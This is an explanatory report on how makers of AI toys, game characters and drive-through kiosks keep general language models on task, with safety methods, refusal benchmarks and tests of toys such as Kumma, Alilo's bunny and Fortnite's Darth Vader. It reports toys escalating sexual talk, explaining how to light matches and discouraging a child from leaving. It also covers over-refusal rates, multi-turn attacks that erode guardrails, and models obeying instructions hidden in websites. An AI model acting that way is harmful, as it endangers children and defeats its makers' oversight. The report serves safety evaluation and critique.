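If instructions are unreliable, a maker can put less ability into the product to begin with, most surely by using a script. A burger kiosk loses very little this way, since customers can order by pressing buttons, but a talking bear loses most of what its buyers are paying for, because a script won't cover unexpected questions such as why the moon follows the car. A possible compromise is to have a general model work out what the child means and then choose from lines a person has written. A reviewer could still read every line, but the bear would have no answer to many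 questions.

Another option is a small model that runs inside the toy. The child's words could then stay at home, and no provider could change the model after the sale. But smaller models tend to give worse answers. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* compared chatbots for Portuguese public services.

In this 2026 comparison, a 70-billion-parameter model that could search documents scored 4.14 on direct questions, slightly above the existing government chatbot's 4.02. An 8-billion-parameter version that could also search them scored 2.84.

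A cheap toy might need an even smaller model, and very small models are bad at recognizing questions outside their job. In Lei and colleagues' test, Qwen-3 1.7B refused only 18.53% of the plain exam questions, and the 0.6B version refused 36.69%. A toy bear running one of these models would try to answer most off-topic questions, often poorly.

A maker can also train a model further to refuse certain requests, but the model may then refuse harmless ones too. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse harmful political requests. Its unsafe responses on broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but its refusals of harmless requests on another test rose from 2% to 74%. On political requests, adding harmless but borderline examples to the training reduced wrongful refusals from 33% to 4%, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 92% to 88%.

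### A second model that checks the answer

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to guarantee mathematically that a chatbot stays on topic, whatever the user types. The method adds a small "guide" model trained only on text about the permitted subject.

The general model drafts an answer, and the system compares how likely each of the two models was to produce that exact text. An on-topic answer is fairly likely under both, while an off-topic answer may be likely under the general model but is very unlikely under the guide, which was not trained on anything like it. If the gap is too large, the system discards the draft and generates another. After a set number of failed drafts, it declines to answer.

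The guarantee works because the guide never sees the user's question, so no clever wording can influence it. For any question, the probability that the system gives a particular answer is at most:

2^(k × N) × T × G

Here N is the answer's length in tokens, k sets the largest permitted gap per token, T is the maximum number of drafts, and G is the probability of the answer under the guide.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the general model gives each a probability of 0.1, and k is 2. The general model's probability for each token may then be up to four times the guide's. The answer passes if the guide gives each token 0.05, a ratio of two, but the system rejects it if the guide gives each token 0.01, a ratio of ten. With one draft allowed, the chance of the answer in the second case cannot exceed 2^20 × 0.01^10, or about one in 100 trillion.

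This limit applies to one exact answer at a time. The researchers couldn't add up the probabilities of the countless ways to phrase an off-topic answer, so they checked the limit on a sample of off-topic texts.

A stricter guarantee makes the system reject more good answers. Emde and colleagues tested the system on medical questions with Llama-3 8B as the general model. Without the restriction, the model got 73.4% of the questions right. When they limited the probability of each sampled off-topic answer to one in 100,000, the score fell to 66.7%. At one in ten billion, it fell to 47.7%.

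The guide also makes mistakes because it doesn't take the question into account. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The guide would probably accept the same answer to a question about how often to shower. It may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. This is a serious problem for a toy, because a dangerous sentence can consist entirely of children's words. A guide trained on picture books might accept a sentence about where to find the matches.

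The toymaker would also have to do some of the work it rented a model to avoid: training the guide and getting the general model's probabilities, which not every rented model provides.

### A model with a dial

In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) try to reduce what the model itself can do. They borrow computer security's principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access it needs.

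Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of numbers, called matrices. The researchers replace each chosen matrix with the product of two thinner ones, whose parts come in a fixed order. An adjustable setting controls how many of those parts the model may use. At the full setting, the product is close to the original matrix. At a lower setting, the model can do a smaller range of calculations, so it may be unable to do something it would otherwise have to refuse. The researchers train the model at the full setting and at random lower ones so that it still works when the setting is reduced.

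The complete system chooses a setting based on each request and applies it. One version starts low and raises the setting when the model seems uncertain. That uses less capability on easy requests. But in a toy, a difficult out-of-scope request could unlock more of the model, so a toymaker would want a fixed maximum.

At moderate settings, a model of one billion parameters still solved almost all easy bracket-matching puzzles, but its accuracy on difficult ones dropped sharply. In a model half that size, some settings reduced performance in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, without lowering it in the other subjects measured. That would be useful for a product that doesn't need dangerous technical knowledge.

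These models are tiny compared with the ones companies rent out, and nobody knows whether the subjects would separate as neatly in a large one. Rauba and colleagues also warn that people might recover the suppressed abilities through persistent prompting or further training. A toymaker can't add the dial to a rented model, because that requires the model's files. The provider would have to offer a low setting, or the toymaker would have to use an open-weight model.

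### Are smaller models safer?

The case for small models depends on a less capable model being easier to keep to a small job. The opposing argument is that stronger models understand their instructions better and so stay within them more often. Lei and colleagues' results in English partly support both arguments. They are given here as rounded percentages, except for the overall score.

| Model | Overall score | In-scope requests accepted | Plain out-of-scope requests refused | Disguised requests refused |
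|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.05 | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.07 | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 77.77 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 79.28 | 87.5 | 99.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 50.92 | 98.5 | 59.6 | 9.1 |

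The leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored well above the same companies' lighter models. But Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were also older than the models above them in the table, so age may explain part of the difference. The two Gemini models are a fairer comparison because they belong to the same generation. They did about equally well on plain requests, but the lighter model answered more than 60% of the disguised ones, while the stronger model answered less than 1%.

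The Qwen results are messier, and a toymaker couldn't have chosen among the models by size alone. The 8B model scored slightly higher than one almost thirty times its size, partly because it refused more readily in general, including one in eight of the requests it should have accepted. The 4B model did far worse than either. When the researchers switched on Qwen's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, the 4B model's score rose to 78.74 and the 32B model's fell from 71.61 to 34.17.

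In other studies, the stronger models did better. In all three families that Varshney and colleagues tested, the larger model broke fewer rules under sustained attack. *Empty Commitments* (2026) looks at chatbots that promise to do something later that they have no means of doing, much as a toy without a memory might promise to remember a child's birthday. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in 4.4% of its responses, compared with 45.9% for open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The comparison isn't entirely even, because GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own responses and ran at a different randomness setting, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

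Kaya and colleagues found exceptions. OpenAI's smaller models sometimes resisted misuse better than its larger ones, while Anthropic's smallest was generally less robust than its larger models. In some tests, the more advanced models were also more likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in a website's text. The researchers suggest this happened because those models were better at following instructions of any kind, including ones they should have ignored.

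A stronger recent model will probably stay within its job more often than a weaker one, though a maker can't assume this about any particular pair. This favours the stronger model when a child is just chatting with a bear. When someone is trying to get dangerous knowledge out of the bear, it also matters how much knowledge the model contains, and a small model may contain less. The light models that many product makers rent are an awkward compromise, because they contain far more knowledge than a toy or a kiosk needs, and the light model in the Gemini comparison was much easier to lead off topic.

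## What have tests of AI toys found?

Toys are probably the most tested of the minor products that run on general models. Since late 2025, campaign groups, journalists and university researchers have bought talking bears, rabbits and robots and written down what they said. Most of the testers were adults trying to make the toys fail, and they often succeeded, though some toys resisted well.

### Four toys in November 2025

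The consumer group PIRG began by buying four toys, which Murray and colleagues describe. Kumma, a bear from FoloToy, cost $99 and came without an age range. Grok, a stuffed rocket from the American company Curio, also cost $99 and was for ages 3 to 12. It is unrelated to xAI's model of the same name. Miko 3, a $199 robot on wheels with an animated face, was for ages 5 to 10. Robot MINI, a $97 plastic robot, couldn't stay online long enough for PIRG to test it.

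Kumma was the only toy whose model was clear. The bear ran on GPT-4o by default, though its owner could choose another model. Curio's fine print listed OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that might receive a child's data, and a Google case study implied that Gemini helped screen conversations on Miko's products. Neither toymaker said which model generated its toy's responses.

PIRG's testers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. A toy could give different answers to the same question, so PIRG presented its results as a sample of what the toys might say.

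When the testers asked where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, Grok refused almost every request, though it suggested a kitchen drawer for the plastic bags. Miko 3 gave locations for plastic bags and matches. Kumma gave locations for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes added that the child should ask an adult.

These answers are less alarming than headlines make them sound, because "in the kitchen drawer" is a guess that could apply to any house, and a child who lives there may already know. Instructions for using a dangerous object are worse, because a four-year-old can't read them on the internet. Kumma explained step by step how to light a match, while also saying that matches were for grown-ups. It gave its most detailed explanation when running Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, rather than GPT-4o. Models from two providers gave poor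 answers through the same bear, which suggests that FoloToy's own instructions and filters were at least part of the problem.

The results for Grok, Curio's toy rocket, support the same conclusion. Curio apparently used OpenAI's technology too, but Grok behaved much better than the bear. The comparison is loose because the two toys may have used quite different OpenAI models.

In short exchanges about sex, drugs and violence, all three toys tended to change the subject or send the child to an adult, though Kumma often answered briefly first. When asked about cocaine, it said that this was a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun, which many parents would consider a good answer. All three toys also answered questions about religion. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, called the Bible "a mix of history and imagination", which some families will object to.

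Kumma did much worse in the long conversations. In one, a researcher discussed a children's cartoon with the bear, then mentioned a single adult term for sexual practices. Kumma, running GPT-4o, explained the term, listed varieties and asked which sounded the most fun. In other conversations it became more graphic and introduced sexual themes that the researcher hadn't raised. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and the researcher did press the subject in the most graphic exchange. But in the first conversation, Kumma did most of the escalating after the researcher mentioned the term.

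### The bunny, the panda and the better bear

R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich published a follow-up for PIRG on 11 December 2025, covering five toys. This time, Alilo's Smart AI Bunny discussed sexually explicit topics. Alilo intends the toy for children aged three and up, and Futurism's *Toys With Emotions* found it on Amazon for $84.99. Kumma had improved by then and no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

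PIRG also wrote that Kumma, Alilo's bunny, Grok and Miko 3 had all told its testers where to find dangerous objects, as *AI toys are telling kids how to find knives* reported that month. The statement covers very different behaviour, since in November Grok had told testers only where to find plastic bags. At least four of the five toys seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's models, but the details were uncertain even for Kumma, the best-known one. Futurism says Kumma ran on GPT-4o mini at the time of its test, while PIRG's report names the full GPT-4o.

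NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* describes a separate test from the same month. The reporters bought Miko 3, Alilo's bunny, Curio's Grok, a FoloToy sunflower and Miiloo, a plush toy from the Chinese company Miriat. They reported that some toys produced sexual content and Chinese Communist Party talking points. Miiloo also gave instructions for lighting a match and sharpening a knife, according to The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story*.

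A year after its first test, PIRG tested seven toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2026*. Two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items, Daily Voice reports. One was the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal that listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The other was Alilo's bunny again, which now helped testers look for batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. Kumma, the worst performer of 2025, cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026).

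The results from the two years don't establish a trend. One of three working toys became sexually explicit in November 2025 and two of seven did in November 2026, but PIRG chose different toys each time and didn't choose them at random. Even if the seven had been a random sample of the AI toys on sale, finding two would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

PIRG's repeat tests of the same toys are more informative. FoloToy's bear did very badly at first, but the company improved it, and its guardrails worked when PIRG tested it again a year later. A $99 toy can therefore have effective guardrails. Alilo's bunny failed in the same way as before, even though the company had a year's warning and had announced a detailed review.

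Other testers reported more cases in November 2026. A yeti toy from Ebloma guided young children to batteries and plastic bags, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that a toy in Britain repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. The toy should not have repeated the request, but this is poor evidence that it would make such a request unprompted.

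### Why long conversations wear guardrails down

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows.

Part of the reason is probably that the toymaker's instructions make up only a small share of each request once a conversation is long. Suppose the instructions take up 200 tokens and each reply another 200. At the first question, the instructions are nearly all of the model's input. After forty exchanges with the full conversation kept, they are followed by 8,000 tokens of the bear's replies, plus whatever the child has said. A language model continues the text it is given, so its earlier answers serve as examples of how the bear speaks. If each of the last three answers was a little franker than the one before, the next will most likely be franker still.

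Lei and colleagues found that one disguised question weakened Llama-3.3's later refusals, which fits this account. But in Varshney and colleagues' tests, asking a few permitted questions beforehand did little harm, while an attacker who adapted over several turns did a lot. So length alone may not do much damage, but it gives a conversation time to drift, and the damage depends on where it drifts.

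That should be only some comfort to parents, because although a five-year-old who talks for an hour about dinosaurs and the moon isn't steering towards anything, Kumma did much of the steering itself. Toys of this kind also encourage children to keep talking. All three working toys in PIRG's first test did so, with follow-up questions, new games or suggestions on a screen, and FoloToy's default instructions tell the model not to try to end the chat. A toymaker that rewards long conversations encourages children to use its product in the conditions where its guardrails are weakest.

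Testers couldn't gradually lead Miko 3 past its boundaries, because it remembered so little of the conversation. In its ordinary mode it seemed to keep nothing between prompts. When a tester said his favourite colour was blue and then asked what it was, the robot couldn't tell him. Even in chat mode, it remembered such details for only a few prompts. A child would find this a bit disappointing, since Miko 3 introduces itself as a best friend. Curio's Grok was less forgetful and still kept its boundaries in long conversations. It would discuss Norse warriors dying in battle but not the weapons they carried.

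### What does 27% measure?

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested the toys Miko 3, Bondu and Grem (also made by Curio) for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Using child accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13, the researchers asked the toys set questions and also played with them freely. They judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children.

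The failures included content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice, unsafe role play and poor personal boundaries. A toy that gives dangerous advice is a more serious problem than one that is too eager to be a child's best friend, but the 27% figure doesn't show how common each kind of failure was.

Common Sense Media compares this 27% figure with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said that the toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the actual rate is "much higher". But the two numbers measure different things, since the 27% is a share of the replies that researchers got, partly with questions meant to probe sensitive topics, and the 4% is a share of families who noticed a problem.

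The rate of inappropriate replies in ordinary play is probably far below 27%. At 27%, a child who asked fifty questions a day would hear about thirteen bad answers daily, and it is hard to believe so few parents would have noticed. The rate could still be well above what parents' reports suggest, because 33% of the parents whose children used AI toys weren't sure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate. Many of them wouldn't have been in the room. Over half of the 1,000 British parents surveyed for BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) would let their children use AI toys or devices unsupervised.

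The poll's 4% figure is also weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because it applies only to parents whose children had used an AI toy. The poll reached 1,004 parents of children up to age eight in December 2025, and 49% of them had bought an AI toy or were considering it, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026). Those whose children had used one must be a much smaller group.

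Nobody has published how often AI toys say something harmful to children who are just playing. The closest evidence is an anecdote. News Made Clear's *AI toy gives unexpected self-harm response in BBC test* (2026), from a site that uses AI to write its news, describes a family who tried AI toys for a week after a BBC test in November 2026 and reported no worrying remarks. This is mildly reassuring at best. If the family had heard a hundred replies without a bad one, a true failure rate of 3% would still be consistent with their experience.

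A better study wouldn't be hard to design. A few hundred families could let researchers read a random sample of their toys' conversations and count the failures that occurred without a tester provoking them. Toymakers that keep transcripts could already do something similar with parents' permission.

### What happens when the tester is three

Adults who probe a toy may also miss failures that only a child would bring out. Researchers at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 young children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the children talk. They also surveyed early-years educators and held discussions with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. According to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, this was the first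 systematic study of how such toys may influence development up to age five.

The researchers kept the study small so that they could watch closely, and they mostly saw awkward interactions. Gabbo talked over children who tried to interrupt and mistook parents' voices for the child's. Several children grew visibly frustrated. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, Gabbo said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. When another three-year-old told it "I'm sad", the toy misheard and replied that it was "a happy little bot" and wanted to keep the fun going.

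Curio's toys respond fairly well when adults ask them about knives. Its Grok toy was among the more cautious in PIRG's first test, and in the BBC's test its Grem toy answered a question about running away from home by directing the user to adults. But Gabbo, another Curio toy, couldn't respond to a sad child. A certificate based only on PIRG's questions would have missed this problem.

A filter on the toy's replies would have missed it too, because "I'm a happy little bot" is harmless by itself and bad only as a reply to what the child had just said. To catch it, a safety system would have to compare the reply with the child's words, and even that may not be enough. The server works from a transcript of the recording, so if the speech recogniser has turned "I'm sad" into something cheerful, the reply looks sensible and only the audio shows the mistake.

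Almost every test of these toys has found that they mishear speech. Miko 3 sometimes heard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for older players, and responded to requests to dance by talking about taunting opponents in the game, even with the age set to five. Common Sense Media also found voice recognition unreliable. The problem is likely to be worse at home, because young children are harder to understand than the adults who did most of the testing. Tests that use typed questions, like the ones on simulated assistants, can't detect mishearing.

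In the BBC's test, a reporter was asking a £75 plush toy how babies are made. When she asked it to define "sexual", it apparently misheard her as talking about killing, which set off a guardrail. It said "I can't help with killing you", told her to call the emergency services and advised her to move away from anything she could hurt herself with. The toy apologised when she said she hadn't mentioned self-harm, according to *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026).

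Much of that reply would be sound for an adult in distress, but coming from a toy rabbit for three-year-olds, it would frighten a child or mean nothing to her. It reads like a model's standard crisis response, written for a different sort of user and never adapted for the toy. Similarly, when a five-year-old said "I love you" to Gabbo, it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." Stricter guardrails wouldn't have prevented either reply and might well have produced more like them.

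The BBC couldn't find out who made My Baby Bunny, a plush toy sold in Britain, despite asking the seller, people in the industry and several possible manufacturers. The toy is also called Doubao, the name of a chatbot from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The shared name may indicate which model the toy uses, or it may be a coincidence.

### Friendship, learning and the long run

When PIRG's testers said they had to go, Kumma politely said goodbye. Grok sometimes did too, but at other times it said "Oh, no. Bummer" and proposed another activity. Miko 3 could be insistent. When one tester asked whether he could go, it showed a scared expression and shook its body, and when another said she wanted to play with her friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. PIRG couldn't tell whether the company had designed that last response to keep a child from leaving or the robot had misunderstood.

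Common Sense Media objects to AI toys as companions even more than to their bad answers. It recommends that children five and under not use AI toys and urges caution up to age 12, because it believes the toys deliberately build emotional attachment and take time away from people and ordinary play. It also points to companies that promote a constant companion but limit free use to 30 hours a month. In its poll, only 22% of parents wanted an AI toy as a companion.

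The features exist, but their effect on children is still mostly conjecture. Nobody has followed a group of children with AI toys for long enough to compare them with children who didn't have one. The children in the Cambridge study hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it. Children also do this with teddy bears that can't talk, and Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, said it might simply reflect their vivid imaginations. She worries that a child may share her feelings with the toy instead of an adult and get no comfort from either.

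Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) bases its argument about play on the rule that a good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy. A child has to invent everything a silent bear says, whereas a talking bear supplies some of the dialogue. Research is needed to establish whether this leaves the child with less to do or gives her more to respond to. Gabbo's handling of the imaginary present suggests that, for now, a talking bear may be worse than a silent one for pretend play.

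Some evidence points to benefits, though most of it comes from products other than toys. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which an AI chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language, and early research on tailored lessons for college students. They add that researchers see a need for systems built for particular lessons, unlike the general chatbots in today's toys. Common Sense Media found that toys could spark children's curiosity, build stories around a child's name and choices, handle simple requests such as a joke or a lion's roar, and reject obvious stereotypes. Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought that AI toys could help children learn to communicate, and one parent wanted to buy one if it was sold.

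None of this shows that a child learns more from an AI toy than from reading a picture book with an adult, but hardly anyone has studied the question. Testers have so far looked for harm, and their tests can't detect much benefit even if it exists.

The toymakers have mostly answered in general terms. Curio told the BBC that child safety guides its product development. It told CapRadio that it supports clearer industry standards on parental control, data collection, "emotional safeguards" and independent evaluation. Paul Clarke, whose company Play Tech AI makes AI toys in Southampton, wasn't surprised by the BBC's findings and said the industry was "crying out" for regulation. None of them has published its own failure rates, which would be the most useful reply.

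### What the toys hear and keep

A toy can answer faultlessly and still record more than a family would like. The first three working toys PIRG tested listened in different ways. One required the child to hold down a button while speaking. Another waited for a wake word and kept recording for ten seconds after the speaker finished. Curio's Grok listened without a button or wake word, which the testers discovered when it joined a conversation they were having nearby.

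A year later, Grok still listened whenever it was on, and so did the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet. The Ropet also unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, even in its Minor Mode, which the company says stops the toy from taking new pictures.

These faults have little to do with how capable the model is. An open microphone is as intrusive with a weak model as with GPT-4o, and a hold-to-talk button would solve most of the problem. The model matters indirectly, because a toy that converses well gives a child reasons to confide in it. The child's words may then pass through the toymaker, a speech-recognition service and a model provider before the toy replies.

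Some toys collect more than speech. Miko's robots gather biometric data, including facial recognition data, and the company may keep it for up to three years, according to AI for Education's *AI Toys Pose Child Safety Risks*, a company blog. Campaigners who reviewed Amazon listings in November 2026 found sellers promising toys that would imitate a relative's voice or monitor a child's emotional development, according to Daily Voice. Murray and colleagues warn that scammers can use recordings to clone a child's voice, and that scammers have already used cloned voices to convince parents that their child had been kidnapped. They don't report a case in which the recording came from a toy.

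In Common Sense Media's poll, 42% of parents wanted AI toys to save no data, and another 27% were comfortable with toys saving data if parents could see and delete it. The second group has a point, because a saved transcript is the only practical way for a parent to learn what a toy said when a child was alone with it. Grem and Bondu provide written transcripts and Miko 3 doesn't, so Miko's customers are less likely to discover a bad answer.

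But a company that stores transcripts for parents also has to prevent other people from reading them. In January 2026, Wired reported that two security researchers were able to read more than 50,000 of Bondu's conversations with children after signing in to the company's website with an ordinary Google account. Bondu fixed the flaw after they reported it.

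## What has happened in games, kiosks and vending machines?

Whereas campaigners and journalists tested AI toys, customers have done much of the testing in games and at drive-throughs, usually because they found it funny, and posted the results online.

### Darth Vader's first morning

Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite on 16 May 2025. Players who recruited him could hold down a button and speak to him. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, which players heard in a recreation of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones, who voiced Vader in the films, had died the year before, and his family had approved the recreation.

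Epic had three layers of protection for Fortnite's AI Darth Vader. Google's model has adjustable safety settings, and an Epic representative said the company had added system instructions and filters, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. Someone who examined the game's code found bans on romantic and sexual language, politics, human trafficking and negative talk about body image. A leaker quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) said Vader was also instructed to "never say or repeat any offensive word".

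PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that the update went live at 7 am Eastern time, and that by 8:30 people were sharing a clip of the streamer Loserfruit swearing at Vader while asking what food he ate. Vader quoted her swear word back to her and added that "such vulgarity does not become you". A plain list of forbidden words, checked against each reply before the synthesiser spoke it, should have caught this. Either Epic's filters had no such list or it didn't work.

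About 40 minutes later, another player posted a clip in which Vader said a homophobic slur, apparently after a question about British slang for cigarettes. GamesRadar+ couldn't rule out that someone had edited the clip, but Epic's reply suggests it was genuine. Epic said Vader had been responding to a prompt about "carcinogens" and that the company had changed the character so it wouldn't answer that way again.

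Other clips were milder. Vader discussed romantic partners, which his instructions forbade, and called Spanish "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders". Near an officially licensed Jeep, he told a player that the Force was a far more potent ally than any Jeep Wrangler. That remark would not harm a child, though the carmaker may have disliked it.

Epic announced a fix at 11:19 am, but it may have made the change well before then, since it told a Kotaku reporter that the fix came within 30 minutes of the problem appearing in the game. If Epic fixed the swearing within half an hour of the first clip, the fix was in place by about 9:00, yet the clip of the slur appeared at about 9:10. The player may have recorded that clip before the fix. It seems more likely that the first fix covered only the swearing, because Epic described its change to the "carcinogens" reply separately, and fixing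 bad replies one at a time leaves others for players to find.

### What Epic could see

Epic's half-hour fix was very fast by the standards of the toy industry, where Alilo's rabbit still had the same fault after a year. Epic runs the game from its own servers, so it could change Vader for everyone at once. The company also benefited from an audience that published his mistakes within minutes.

Epic had less evidence when nobody posted a clip. It processed players' speech to generate replies but stored neither the audio nor the transcripts, according to Disney, which owns the character. This protected children's privacy but meant Epic couldn't search the morning's conversations for other slurs after learning of the first. It could still respond during a session. Players could report Vader's remarks, and Epic told Game File that he would leave the squad of anyone who repeatedly tried to make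 him break the rules. That player couldn't recruit him again in the same session. The software must therefore recognise such attempts as they happen, and Epic could in principle count them without storing what anyone said, but it hasn't published a count.

Fortnite players under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if that was higher, could talk to the AI Darth Vader only after a parent switched the feature on. Aftermath's *Fortnite's AI Darth Vader Has, Predictably, Been A Comedy Of Errors* describes a new parental control for voice and written communication with AI features. This is a better arrangement than a talking bear offers, because a parent can't easily remove the AI from the bear and keep the rest of the toy. However, it depends on the child having given Fortnite their true age.

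After the fixes, some players complained that Vader had become boring. One wrote that he had been fun for one night. Part of the fun had been making him misbehave, though the novelty may simply have worn off.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also objected, but for a reason unrelated to what the AI Vader said. It filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, for replacing performers' work with an AI voice without notice or bargaining.

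### Thirty-six more characters

Epic released its tool for outside developers, who build their own games inside Fortnite, in April 2026 for testing only, according to Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026). Developers describe a character in a prompt, choose a voice and let players talk to it. They have been able to publish games made with the tool since 30 July, the date Epic had announced in *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). By then Epic had also prepared voices and personalities for 36 of its own characters.

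This adds another company or hobbyist to the chain. Google supplies the model, Epic supplies the tool and its safety filters, and a creator who may be working alone writes the character. Epic forbids characters that play a date or romantic partner, and characters designed to give medical or mental health guidance or to get around the filters. Creators who break these rules can lose their accounts. Epic keeps far more control than OpenAI does in its arrangement with toymakers, because every conversation passes through Epic's filters, whatever the creator has written.

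Epic Games seems to have added some of the other restrictions because of what happened with Vader. Creators can't edit 17 of its best-known characters, including Peely, a walking banana, or use the feature on islands built for brands, according to the company's instructions for creators. Epic doesn't give a reason in the instructions, but the Jeep clip suggests one. The characters forget everything at the end of each round, which probably helps with safety too, because a player has less time to get a character to misbehave than a child has with a bear that is on all afternoon.

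The new characters can also trigger actions in the game. In Epic's example, the software opens the city gates once a player convinces a gatekeeper of their worth. Players are meant to talk their way in, and the worst outcome is that an undeserving player succeeds, but the same design is riskier when the character controls a cash register.

These islands have apparently run since July without a scandal like Vader's. That is mildly encouraging and may mean that a newer model and tighter rules have helped. But characters made by hobbyists attract fewer streamers than Darth Vader did, and a swearing game character was no longer news by 2026. Epic gives creators charts of how players use the characters, but it hasn't published totals for conversations or blocked replies.

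### Eighteen thousand cups of water

Fast-food chains have put voice ordering in front of many more people. At a drive-through, the software matches the customer's spoken order to the menu and sends it to the kitchen, often while an employee listens on a headset. The chains seldom say which language model they use, if any, so these systems are weaker evidence about frontier-grade models than Vader is, but they are good evidence about what happens when the public talks to a machine built for a small task.

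Early trials went badly, so McDonald's ended one with IBM at more than 100 restaurants in 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide*). One customer had received bacon on ice cream, and another had hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets added to their order.

Taco Bell began using AI to take drive-through orders in 2023 and had it in more than 500 American restaurants by the summer of 2025, when videos of its mistakes spread. In one, a man ordered 18,000 cups of water and seemingly crashed the system. In another, the system kept asking a man what he would like to drink with the large Mountain Dew he had ordered. Dane Mathews, the chain's technology chief, said the system sometimes let him down and sometimes really surprised him, and that people were better placed to take orders when a restaurant was busy, according to the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks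 AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters*.

Taco Bell went on to expand the system, even though news reports had said it was retreating. By June 2026 the system was in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states, up from about 100 in 13 states in 2024, according to FER's *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*. The supplier says that ordering takes no longer than with an employee and that restaurants with the system keep their staff longer. The supplier has a commercial interest in making these claims, but Taco Bell had two more years of its own figures when it signed the new deal and presumably looked at them.

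In 2025 Taco Bell said that the system had successfully processed two million orders, an average of only 4,000 for each of the 500 restaurants. Hi Auto, a rival supplier, claims more than 100 million orders a year from about 1,000 restaurants, or roughly 270 per restaurant per day. At that rate, a restaurant would take 4,000 orders in about two weeks. Most of the Taco Bell restaurants may have received the system only recently or used it for part of the day, or the company may have left out orders in which an employee had to step in. The two million total is therefore weak evidence of how well the system worked at any one restaurant.

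### How often does the machine get the order wrong?

The best public figures come from Intouch Insight, a Canadian company that pays shoppers to order food and fill in a questionnaire. In June and July 2025 they placed 120 orders at three chains that were introducing voice AI. The restaurants got 83% of these orders right, compared with 87% in the main study, according to Intouch Insight's *Dutch Bros and Chick-fil-A Lead in Satisfaction, Taco Bell Dominates Speed* (2025). When an employee stepped in to help the AI, accuracy rose to 95%.

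A year later the AI restaurants had caught up. Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) gives an accuracy of 90.8% for 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI, compared with an average of 89.3% for all 13 chains in the main study. The AI restaurants were almost exactly as fast as others of the same brands and much more likely to suggest a larger meal.

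The 90.8% accuracy figure appears to cover all 120 visits, including 28 on which the AI took no part of the order. The AI took part in the other 92 and completed 77 orders by itself. A score of 90.8% corresponds to 109 correct orders out of 120, and no whole number of orders out of 92 or 77 gives the same figure. It is a fair measure of the restaurants' accuracy, but the AI's own accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower. The improvement since 2025 comes to ten more correct orders out of 120, and some of that may be luck.

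Nearly three in ten customers repeated part of their order, and 21.7% found the AI difficult. One shopper asked for chilli instead of fries with a combo meal, received both and paid for the extra side.

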